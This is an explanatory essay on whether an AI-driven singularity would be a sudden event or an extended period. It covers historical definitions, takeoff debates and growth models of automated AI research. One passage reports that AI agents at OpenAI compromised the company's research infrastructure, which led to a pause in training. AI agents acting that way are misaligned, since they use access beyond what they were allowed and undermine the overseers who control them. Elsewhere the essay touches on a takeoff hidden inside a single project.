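# Automated AI research and the singularity: a single event or an extended period?

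## What is the difference between a singularity event and a singularity period?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical stage of history in which intelligence greater than any human's advances technology so quickly that life becomes fundamentally different. In most current versions of the idea, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do part of the work of building better AI systems, the better systems do more of it, and progress speeds up. People who take this possibility seriously disagree about how long the singularity would last. Some expect a singularity event, a break so short that later historians could date it to a single moment. Others expect a singularity period, which would unfold over years without one decisive moment.

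They disagree partly about facts and partly about words, and an imaginary history helps to separate the two. Suppose someone in 2036 looks back and measures AI progress in "2025-years", where one unit is the amount AI systems improved during 2025. The figures are invented.

| Year | Progress during the year | Total since the start of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1 | 1 |
| 2026 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 2027 | 2 | 4.5 |
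| 2028 | 3 | 7.5 |
| 2029 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 2030 | 9 | 21.5 |
| 2031 | 20 | 41.5 |
| 2032 | 20 | 61.5 |
| 2033 | 10 | 71.5 |
| 2034 | 5 | 76.5 |
| 2035 | 3.5 | 80 |

A historian who favors the event reading would point out that half of all the progress, 40 of 80 units, fell in 2031 and 2032. On a chart from 1950 to 2100, those two years take up about one percent of the width, so the line looks like a step. The historian would probably also date the event, perhaps to the week in early 2031 when a leading company found that its AI systems could continue its research without the human staff.

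A colleague who favors the period reading can use the same table. The pace had already risen by half in 2026, and it never grew by more than a factor of about 2.2 from one year to the next. The famous week in 2031 came after the staff had spent five years handing over one task after another, and people living through it noticed little change from the month before. On this account, the singularity ran from roughly 2028 to 2034.

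Both historians are right about what happened, but they define the singularity on different time scales. One applies the word to the peak, and the other applies it to the whole rise and fall. If the same 40 units had arrived within three weeks in 2031, "period" would be a poor description, since hardly any government or company can change course that quickly. If the pace had instead reached 3 in 2028 and stayed there for decades, the first historian would have no peak to date. Evidence can help show which of these histories the real one will resemble, but it can't settle what to call the one in the table.

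### Where the words come from

The term "singularity" entered this discussion in the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam paraphrased a conversation with John von Neumann about accelerating technology that seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Von Neumann apparently meant ordinary technical progress, not superhuman machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he argued, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind.

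He did not say how long the explosion would take, and his essay can be read as describing either an event or a period. He thought it fairly probable that anyone able to build a machine of ordinary human ability could get an ultraintelligent one for double the cost, which suggests a short step from one to the other. But he also pictured a machine that could "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Until an ultraintelligent machine existed, he expected the best intellectual work to come from people and machines working closely together. He guessed that what these partnerships achieved by about 1980 would attract large grants for further development, which would also be a feedback loop, but a slow one that depended on funding bodies.

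Two terms now cover what Good described. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI systems help make better AI systems, which contribute more in turn. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a mathematical study from Oxford University, uses the term very broadly. He applies it whether humans still do almost all of the work or none of it, whether a system edits its own files or builds an entirely new system, and even when the gains quickly fizzle out. An *intelligence explosion* is recursive self-improvement strong enough that AI progress keeps accelerating. Recursive self-improvement can happen without an intelligence explosion. For example, if AI tools made every researcher twice as fast and then got no better at helping, progress would rise to a higher speed and stay there.

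Intelligence explosions can also differ in what the AI systems have to improve. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a software intelligence explosion, in which better software is enough to keep progress accelerating, a second type that also needs better chip designs, and a third that needs faster chip production as well. Training a new model takes much less time than building a chip factory, so an explosion that has to wait for new factories would look more like a period.

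Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, made "singularity" the usual word. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, he predicted that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence. These could arise from computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, close links between people and computers, or biological improvement of the brain. He described the singularity as the point at which people would have to discard their models of the world and "a new reality rules". In the magazine version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), he changed "our models" to "our old models", a milder claim because it leaves room for new models that work.

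Vinge expected great speed because of an analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run "what if" experiments in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at far higher speeds would pull away from humans as humans pulled away from animals, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". When he wondered what would come next, he thought in terms of "a month or two (or a day or two)". This is the classic event reading. Vinge said he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030, but he expected symptoms for years beforehand, including the automation of higher and higher-level jobs and a faster spread of radical ideas.

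The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the word, described the singularity as a longer period. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), defines it as "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil based this on a long-run trend in which, by his estimate, the pace of technical change doubles every decade. At that rate, the whole twentieth century amounted to about twenty years of progress at the speed of the year 2000. The next twenty years' worth would take fourteen years, and the twenty after that only seven.

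Kurzweil did not think that this growth would become infinite. From a mathematical perspective, he wrote, "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite". The curve looks vertical only to people whose minds have not sped up with it. Although his is the best-known definition of the singularity as a period, he also calls it an "imminent event" in the same chapter, and elsewhere in the book he sets a date for it, 2045. He was probably describing the same curve from close up and from far away, as the historians of the imaginary 2030s do.

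Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and a founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sorted the different usages of "singularity" into three schools (MIRI, 2007). He linked Kurzweil with accelerating change, Vinge with an event horizon beyond which nobody can predict, and Good and himself with the intelligence explosion. The three ideas support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, extending today's smooth curves of progress to the year 2099 contradicts Vinge, who held that nobody can foresee what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the explosion school, which holds that smarter machines would push progress off the old curve.

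Yudkowsky also rejected an older definition, in which the singularity is the time when technology develops fastest, just before progress starts to slow. In the table above, that would be 2031 and 2032. He objected that nothing follows from this definition. Any process that speeds up and later slows down has a fastest moment, including processes that nobody would call a singularity.

### Infinite growth, jumps and new regimes

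These disagreements arise because people use "singularity" to mean three different things. The three are easy to confuse because each looks like a steep line on a chart.

One is a quantity that becomes infinite in a model. Take the number one divided by the years remaining until the start of 2036. At the start of 2026 its value is 0.1. At the start of 2035 it is 1, with a month to go it is 12, and with an hour to go it is 8,760. At midnight it has no value at all, because division by zero has no answer. Only this is a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. When a model of AI progress contains one, Ord explains, the model has a vertical asymptote, a date before which the quantity passes every finite level. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes real AI capability will do this. Researchers typically expect their model to stop matching reality somewhere before the fatal date,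 and the model can still be useful if it fits a large part of the climb. (Whether the AI research loop could follow such a curve even for a while depends on how quickly each round of improvement gets shorter.)

Another is a jump, in which capability suddenly rises far above its earlier trend. If AI systems had improved by about one unit a year and then gained ten units over a weekend, that would be a jump, whatever came afterwards.

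The remaining one is a change of regime, in which progress moves to a new and faster pace because something different now drives it. The shift from farming to industry is the standard example. A regime can change without any jump. If the interest rate on a savings account rises from 3 percent to 30 percent, the balance doesn't change overnight, and a month later it is only slightly larger than it would have been. But the money now doubles in under three years instead of more than twenty. A windfall paid into an account that keeps earning 3 percent would be the opposite case, a jump with no new regime.

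Infinite growth does not require a jump either. The fraction in the example above rises smoothly on every day before the last, a little more steeply each day. Smooth growth can therefore be fast, so evidence that AI progress has been smooth so far doesn't by itself count against a very short singularity.

Kurzweil, in these terms, predicted a new regime and denied that growth would be infinite. Vinge also predicted a new regime, using that word, and expected people to enter it by something close to a jump. His separate point about discarded models concerns what people can foresee, and forecasting can fail during a jump or over ten years of confusing change. A jump would be a singularity event almost by definition. A change of regime would be an event if it took a few weeks and a period if it took most of a decade.

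### Fast and slow takeoff

AI risk researchers now seldom say "singularity" and more often argue about *takeoff*. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, an entry on a forum where much of this argument has taken place, defines takeoff as the passage from some threshold of ability, often "human-level", to superintelligence able to control the fate of civilization. A slow or "soft" takeoff lasts years or decades, while a fast or "hard" one, also known as "foom", lasts minutes, days or months. The labels can mislead, and AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, cites the example of the researcher Paul Christiano, who predicts a "slow takeoff" but thinks an intelligence explosion very likely. His slow takeoff builds up continuously and ends in hyperbolic growth, the kind shown by the fraction above.

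The dispute goes back to blog posts that Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote in late 2008, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools, keep the gains to itself, and expand suddenly once it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance. His nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools and led a skilled team that pursued this idea. The team produced hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and did not come to dominate any industry. Hanson argued that this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually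 accumulate across a large community of builders and users. He counted at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Yudkowsky answered that all earlier progress had left the process or mind doing the improving almost unchanged. Natural selection produced cats and dinosaurs, but the way selection worked hardly changed. Scientists built on one another's discoveries with the same kind of brain that the first farmers had. He argued that an AI able to redesign its own thinking would have no such fixed part, so past growth rates were a poor guide to it. Hanson replied that this was a new and untested theory, whereas he was relying on long-vetted social science. He added that a feedback loop produces a real foom only if it is much stronger than the effects that dampen it, such as diminishing returns.

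Engelbart's failure is decent evidence about loops in which people remain the slow part. It is much weaker evidence about a loop that no longer needs people, which was the case Yudkowsky had in mind. But Yudkowsky's argument at that point rested on analogy, as he admitted, and it gave no way to work out how strong the loop would be.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed more sharply about where growth would happen than about how fast it would be. Hanson's extrapolation from past growth implied, in Yudkowsky's summary, an economy that doubles every month. But Hanson expected the growth to be spread across a whole economy of firms that trade with and copy one another, while Yudkowsky expected it in one project that leaves everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought a foom would be fast by human standards, but said that his core argument did not require it to happen in a week and would still hold if it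 took two years. Hanson pointed out that if outsiders could see the AI after the first year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that he still meant a foom inside a single project, and that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of. A two-year takeoff could therefore be a short singularity period for the people inside the project and a singularity event for everyone who hears about it at the end.

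## How can AI research speed itself up?

Hanson's objection to a sudden takeoff was that a feedback loop runs away only if it is much stronger than the effects that dampen it. To judge how strong the AI research loop is, we need to know what has to happen between one improvement and the next. AI companies now publish some of these details, and economists have an equation for research that fits the loop fairly well.

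### One pass around the loop

Suppose a company wants to use less computing power to train its next AI model, and someone suggests having the model skip text it already predicts well. If the idea works, the company can train an equally good model on fewer chips, or a better one on the same chips. But the idea first has to get through several steps, and AI does much more of the work at some steps than at others.

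People still make most of the decisions about which ideas to pursue. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of the output of its researchers' coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs on their own) between January and August 2026. But agents can come up with ideas when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment in which agents based on the company's Claude models worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 percent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about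 $18,000 of computing power. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also tested how well its models choose the next step in an investigation. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off on a detour, and asked the models what they would have done. Another Claude model, given the outcome of each session, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 percent of the time.

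Next, someone has to write the code that makes the model skip passages. AI does most of this work. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Engineers now direct and review this code, and review has become a new bottleneck. AI can do some of the reviewing too. Anthropic tested an automated reviewer on its past code changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

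The company would then try the skipping rule on a few small models, because a full-size test would cost too much. Agents can start, watch and repair these runs. When a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to find the obscure setting responsible, work that would normally take two to three days. Agents still often need help with longer tasks. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Experiments also need chips, even when they take little human time, and OpenAI thinks computing power may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

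If the small tests go well, the company combines the skipping rule with other improvements and trains a full-size model. Most of this step is waiting, since training runs can currently take three months or more (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*). An AI researcher that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for the chips to finish. Companies can avoid some of the delay by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

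The company then has to find out what the new model can do and whether it is safe to use. Agents help run the tests, but people decide whether to go ahead, and they can decide not to. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and, for two weeks, paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) on its latest models intended for release.

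Finally, the company can put the new model to work on the next idea almost immediately. If the skipping rule made the model cheaper to run, the company can run more copies of it. If the rule made the model more capable, each copy can do more.

Speeding up one of these steps helps only up to a point. If coding takes half of each pass and AI makes it instant, the pass takes half as long, and better coding can't shorten it further. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. The staff can move to whatever work is left, so if AI does 95 percent of the tasks, people can put 20 times as much effort into the remaining 5 percent. They can't exceed that 20-fold increase unless AI takes over more of the remaining tasks. Most mathematical models of the loop avoid this complication by starting at the point where AI can do everything.

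### Eth and Davidson's toy model

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson gave the now-standard statement of the argument in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025). They imagine AI systems that can replace any remote worker in AI research. Holding the number of chips fixed from then on, they ask whether better software alone could make progress faster and faster.

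One toy model measures progress in research papers. At the start, the available chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AI researchers, which together write two papers a month. The easy discoveries have already been made, so the next doubling of efficiency takes more than two papers. It will still take less time than the first if it needs fewer than four.

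| Papers needed for the first three doublings | AI researchers at work | Months each doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Research gets harder in all three cases. When the number of papers triples each time, the growing workforce can't keep up and progress slows, which Eth and Davidson call a "fizzle". When the number doubles, the workforce keeps pace exactly and growth is exponential. When it rises by only half, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. Infinitely many doublings would then take eight months in total, so in the model, efficiency becomes infinite eight months after AI takes over the research. Physical limits would slow progress before then, but Eth and Davidson think those limits could be far above the first systems that can replace human researchers.

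### The growth equation

The toy model is a special case of an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research improves technology:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

Here *A* is the level of technology. For AI research it usually means software efficiency, the amount of work that AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power. The left side, *dA/dt*, is how fast *A* rises. *L* is the amount of research labor, *δ* (delta) is a constant for how productive each researcher is, and ^ means "to the power of". The other two letters stand for frictions.

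*λ* (lambda) measures how much researchers get in one another's way, with lower values meaning more wasted effort. If it is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. If it is 0.5, doubling the number makes progress only about 41 percent faster, because some researchers try the same ideas at the same time or wait for colleagues to finish.

*β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If beta is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays constant, the technology's percentage growth rate falls by about 29 percent each time the technology doubles, because the researchers have used up the easier ideas. A fixed research staff therefore can't sustain even exponential growth. In Jones's original paper, the technology also allows the population to grow, and the additional people make up for the harder ideas.

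With AI, software can supply the research labor. If AI systems do all the research, the amount of labor is the computing power available for them, *C*, multiplied by their efficiency, *A*. Chan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, each day. In a test of AI research skills, models generated about 500,000 tokens on tasks of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though Chan and colleagues allow for a factor of ten either way. If the software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run the equivalent of 40 million researchers.

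This estimate assumes that AI systems as good as human experts will cost no more to run than today's systems, which may be far too optimistic at first. Eth and Davidson note that the earliest ones might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought. Ten million of them would then do the work of only a few thousand people. The loop would start with a smaller effective workforce but operate in much the same way, since every later gain in efficiency would still enlarge that workforce.

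Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* gives:

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If the number of chips stays fixed, only *A*, the quality of the software, can change on the right side of the equation, so the speed of improvement is proportional to *A*^(1 + λ − β). When *A* doubles, the workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ. Ideas also get harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. The growth rate therefore rises with every doubling if λ is larger than β, and falls if β is larger.

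Researchers usually express this comparison as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, called the *returns to software research*. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research doubles. The threshold is one because each doubling of efficiency supplies one doubling of AI labor. If *r* is above one, the loop gains more labor than it needs to maintain its pace, and progress accelerates. If *r* is below one, progress slows but doesn't stop. In the toy model, where AI researchers never duplicate work and λ is 1, *r* is about 0.6 when the number of papers triples and about 1.7 when it rises by half.

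Some papers, such as Ord's, use *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β instead of the ratio λ/β. Both have their threshold at 1, but their values otherwise differ. If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and the exponent is 1.5.

### How long would an explosion take?

An *r* above one does not determine how long the acceleration would last. Suppose AI has just taken over all the research, the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months, and β is 0.5. Each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before, so the timeline depends on λ.

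| λ | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain | Infinite efficiency in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 7% longer | 11 months | 7 years | Never |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 7% shorter | 3 months | 3.7 years | After about 7.5 years |
| 1 | 2 | 29% shorter | 8 days | 20 months | After about 20 months |

The last column gives the total time for all the doublings. With lambda at 0.6, the doublings take 6 months, then 5.6, then 5.2, and so on, and the total approaches 90 months without passing it. With lambda at 1, the times shrink faster, so the total stays below 21 months.

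Both cases cross the threshold for an intelligence explosion as usually defined, but the one with *r* at 2 would feel like an event and the one with *r* at 1.2 like an extended period. With *r* at 2, software efficiency rises a thousandfold in less than two years, and doublings that once took six months take about a week. With *r* at 1.2, each doubling takes longer than a month for the first six years, so people would live through most of a decade of steadily faster progress before anything like a sudden break.

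People living through such a period might not know that they had crossed the threshold. After two years, software efficiency would have doubled about 4.5 times with *r* at 1.2 and 3.6 times with *r* at 0.8. Because AI software efficiency is hard to measure, people could easily mistake one case for the other, even though progress eventually explodes in the first and gradually slows down in the second.

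The times in the table also depend on how long the first doubling takes. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, and guess that the huge new workforce might cut this to a month or two when AI takes over the research. If the first doubling took one month instead of six, every time in the table would be one-sixth as long. A thousandfold gain would then take only about 14 months even with *r* at 0.8, compared with 3.7 years with *r* at 1.2 and a six-month first doubling. Progress that is slowing down could therefore reach a thousandfold gain sooner than progress that is accelerating from a slower start.

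Eth and Davidson make a similar point with *r* at 0.7. If the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. They think this may be roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today with the help of more and better chips. But it would happen without new chips, and at a time when AI could already do all the work of AI researchers. With *r* at 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. The threshold separates progress that speeds up from progress that slows down, but both can be fast enough to cause trouble.

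### What the argument assumes

Eth and Davidson estimated from historical data that *r* was probably above one. They concluded that a software intelligence explosion was "at least decently likely" if AI automated all AI research, the number of chips stayed fixed and nobody intervened to slow it. They also considered whether a shortage of chips for experiments or the length of training runs might prevent it, and thought AI researchers could plausibly work around both.

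The most important assumption is full automation. Once *L* equals *C* × *A*, no task needs a person, so Amdahl's law no longer limits the loop. The AI companies of 2026 have not reached that point. Their staff still choose the problems and decide which results to trust, so it would be a mistake to apply the table to them and start counting from today. The equation can include a mixture of human and AI labor, with the AI share growing over time, but the loop is weaker as long as people do an essential part of the work.

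It is also unclear what *A* should measure. A company can easily count how many more copies of a system it can run after a gain in efficiency, but it can't easily say how many ordinary AI researchers one brilliant one is worth. Eth and Davidson count a gain in capability as a doubling if the new system gets as much research done as twice as many copies of the old one would. Chan and colleagues warn that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers may not replace one genius, in which case models that count researchers would underrate gains in capability. Ord argues that because *A* stands for efficiency, the equation describes a "labour explosion" and not really an intelligence explosion. He sees it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves smarter, and would presumably do so when that helped more.

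These objections suggest that the loop could be stronger than the model implies. A more serious doubt is whether lambda and beta would stay the same through ten or twenty doublings, since a change could make the loop either stronger or weaker. Eth and Davidson defend a constant *r* partly by analogy with transistors and solar panels, whose costs have fallen for decades by a fairly steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. They also argue that if a field contains many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, steady progress should require exponentially growing effort. They admit that this evidence is mostly indirect or speculative, and that a mistake here could overturn their analysis. Chan and colleagues add that economists have checked such equations against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than software that doubles every few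 weeks.

People might also change the result on purpose. In the equation, growth is steadily exponential only if *r* is exactly one, which would be unlikely to happen by chance. But Eth and Davidson suggest that governments and companies might hold progress close to that line by putting up barriers when it seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments imposed lockdowns when COVID cases rose and lifted them when cases fell. This could turn an explosion into a long period of fast growth, but only if each round of the loop took long enough for people to notice the change and agree on a response. The equation omits such delays and treats every improvement as speeding up research at once, even when the next model needs three months of training before it can do any work.

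## Can the loop run away in a finite time?

Infinite growth is much harder to reach in a model that includes such delays. In his August 2026 study, Ord finds that whether a feedback loop reaches infinity in a finite time depends mostly on how quickly the passes around the loop get shorter, and hardly at all on how much each pass adds. He starts with a loop that has no delays, as the economists do, and then adds them.

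### Growth without delays

Suppose that the speed of improvement depends only on how good AI already is:

dA/dt = f(A)

Here *A* is capability and *f* is any rule that turns capability into speed. (The growth equation for AI research is the case in which *f* is a power of *A*.) To find out how long the climb takes, divide it into tiny gains. Each takes a time equal to its size divided by the speed at that point, so the climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity takes

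t* = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, *A* passes every finite level before the date *t**. If it is infinite, no such date exists, however steep the curve gets. Ord calls this the blow-up condition, and adds that *f* must stay above zero throughout, since otherwise *A* stops rising.

The table compares three rules. In each case *A* starts at 2 and the first doubling takes one year.

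| Speed of improvement is proportional to | Years taken by the first four doublings | Doublings after ten years | When A becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 | Never |
| A × log A | 1, 0.58, 0.42, 0.32 | 1,023 | Never |
| A² | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | – | After 2 years |

In the middle row, the doublings get shorter forever, but too slowly for their total time to stay finite. The first doubling takes one year, the first three take two years, the first seven take three, and the first fifteen take four. This growth is doubly exponential, because the exponent itself grows exponentially. It is *super-exponential*, meaning that it eventually outpaces every exponential, but not *singular*, meaning that it becomes infinite at a finite date. When *f* is a power of *A*, any growth faster than exponential is singular, so it is easy to assume that the two terms mean the same thing.

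The roboticist Hans Moravec had come across the gap earlier, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), where he imagined computers producing the knowledge that makes computers faster. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, and the model went to infinity in a finite time. He thought this too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he weakened the assumption step by step. He got an ordinary exponential when computing power grew in proportion to knowledge, but the model still went to infinity in a finite time when computing power grew with the square of knowledge.

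Four years later, in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) found that *A* becomes infinite in a finite time if its growth rate is *A* raised to any power above one, although a power close to one puts the date far off. In his units, *A* becomes infinite at time 1 if it grows at a rate of *A*², at time 10 if the power is 1.1, and at time 100 if it is 1.01. When he instead set the growth rate to *A* multiplied by one plus its logarithm, *A* grew as a double exponential, which never becomes infinite in a finite time. Squaring the logarithm made *A* infinite in a finite time again. Multiplying instead by the logarithm of the logarithm, and so on, gave faster growth that still stayed finite at any finite time.

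Ord describes one way a real research loop could fall into this gap. If *A* is the number of AI researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as *A* grows because they learn from one another, the speed could be proportional to *A* × log *A*. Kurzweil also preferred this equation, because he doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the gap is narrow, and duplicated work or harder ideas could easily move a loop out of it. Ord would have treated the gap as little more than a curiosity if delays did not make it much wider.

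### Growth in steps

When a microphone is 30 meters from its loudspeaker, feedback builds in steps, because each increase in volume takes about a tenth of a second to travel back through the air before the system can amplify it again. Listeners hear a smooth rise, and a smooth equation describes it well enough. Ord points out that the steps in AI research can last months or even years, which is too long to ignore.

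Under the *A*² rule, starting from 2 and now without rescaling time, the smooth version of *A* becomes infinite after half a unit of time. If AI can improve only at the end of each full unit, *A* goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then 3,263,442. Every value is finite, and only finitely many passes fit in before any given date. So as long as the passes have a minimum length, *A* can't become infinite by a fixed date, whatever *f* is.

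The passes therefore have to get shorter. Ord calls the length of one pass the *generation time*, a term that researchers also use for epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If *T*ₙ is the length of pass number *n* and Δ*A*ₙ is the amount that it adds to capability, his theorem reads:

A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if Σ Tₙ is finite and Σ ΔAₙ is infinite.

For the loop to run away, all the passes together must take a finite time, and their combined gains must have no limit. Ord calls the time requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps.

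The proof is short. If the passes take infinitely long in total, only finitely many finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so *A* is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, *A* stays below some fixed level even after infinitely many passes. But if the total time is finite and the total gain is infinite, infinitely many passes finish by a finite date, and *A* exceeds every finite level by then.

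A loop can't make up for failing one condition by doing extremely well on the other. Ord illustrates this with two loops. In the first, successive passes take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, and each multiplies *A* by 2 to the power *A*. The total time grows without limit, so *A* never becomes infinite. In the second, pass *n* takes 1/*n*^1.01 years, which is barely shorter, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. These passes take about 101 years in total, and *A* becomes infinite at the end of that time.

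Starting from 1, the loop that never becomes infinite takes *A* past 2,000 in less than two years, and three months later *A* has 620 digits. The loop that does become infinite adds about 21 to *A* in its first 19 years. Ord's theorem classifies loops by their eventual behavior, which can be a very poor guide to their first few decades.

The example also shows how the generation time differs from the more familiar doubling time. In the *A*² series above, every pass takes one unit of time, but the first pass contains about 1.6 doublings and the fourth almost 11, so the doubling time shrinks toward zero while the generation time stays constant. Ord concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity, which is hard to find in the smooth equations, is the default once a loop runs in steps.

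### A loop with a minimum pass length

Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985) presented the first well-known model of this kind. Solomonoff observed that the cost of computing halved about every four years, and assumed that this rate depended on the size of the computer science community. Once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the next halving would take two years instead of four, and the lower cost would make it possible to run more artificial scientists.

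Solomonoff's equations reach what he called the "infinity point" under any constant budget. If each year's spending at first bought machines equal to the whole human community, the point arrived after about four and a half years. At a tenth of that budget it took 11 years, and at a hundredth about 21, less than five times as long as at the full budget. Solomonoff did not take the infinity literally. He wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he forecast only that growth would be at least hundredfold during the 11 years.

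In Ord's simpler version, AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They run on those computers, so they then work twice as fast. The next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. All the doublings together take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Both of Ord's conditions hold, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four.

Now suppose that no pass can take less than three months, perhaps because someone has to manufacture and test the new machines.

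| Years since the start | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | – | 512 |
| 6 | – | 8,192 |

The two histories are identical for three years and nine months, so nobody could tell from the speeds alone which one they were in. Then one ends and the other settles into 16-fold growth a year, which is extremely fast by the standards of computer hardware but still an ordinary exponential. With a minimum doubling time of one month, growth would settle at 4,096-fold a year, and with a minimum of one year, speed would double annually.

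The table assumes that each pass brings exactly one doubling. If a larger AI workforce gets more done in each pass, a minimum pass length still rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but growth keeps accelerating. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a version of the growth equation in which improvements reach the AI workforce only after a fixed delay. It sets the returns to software research at about 1.4, a value borrowed for illustration, not as a forecast. Software efficiency then becomes infinite after about 17 months if there is no delay, but never does if there is a fixed delay of any length. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of efficiency eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. At that pace, software that had become a thousand times more efficient would be about a million times more efficient 6.4 months later, and a trillion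 times after another 6.4 months.

Burtsev (2026) reaches the same speed limit by a different argument in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. He models how a small gain in AI capability grows or fades over successive development cycles. More money, chips or staff can speed up this growth only until the length of the cycle becomes the bottleneck. After that, faster growth requires a shorter cycle or stronger feedback.

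Delays thus turn an infinite explosion into a finite one, which may still be enormous. The proof by Li and colleagues applies only if all the feedback is delayed, so it doesn't cover loops in which some improvements help with research immediately.

Chance can also make the date of an explosion uncertain. In the version without delays, Li and colleagues let improvements arrive at random. If each improvement makes the software 1 percent better, the model reaches infinity between 15.5 and 17.9 months in 90 percent of cases. If each doubles the software's level, the range widens to between 10 and 32 months, and with tenfold breakthroughs it runs from 7 months to almost five years. Even forecasters who knew every parameter exactly would face this uncertainty, and it would not shrink relative to the time remaining as the date came closer.

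### Phases and ceilings

Ord's examples of how long a pass could take range from seconds to decades. It can take an AI agent only seconds to redesign its own scaffold, the program that gives the model its instructions and tools. It takes months to find a better way to do pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. It would take decades to develop a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits on today's chips.

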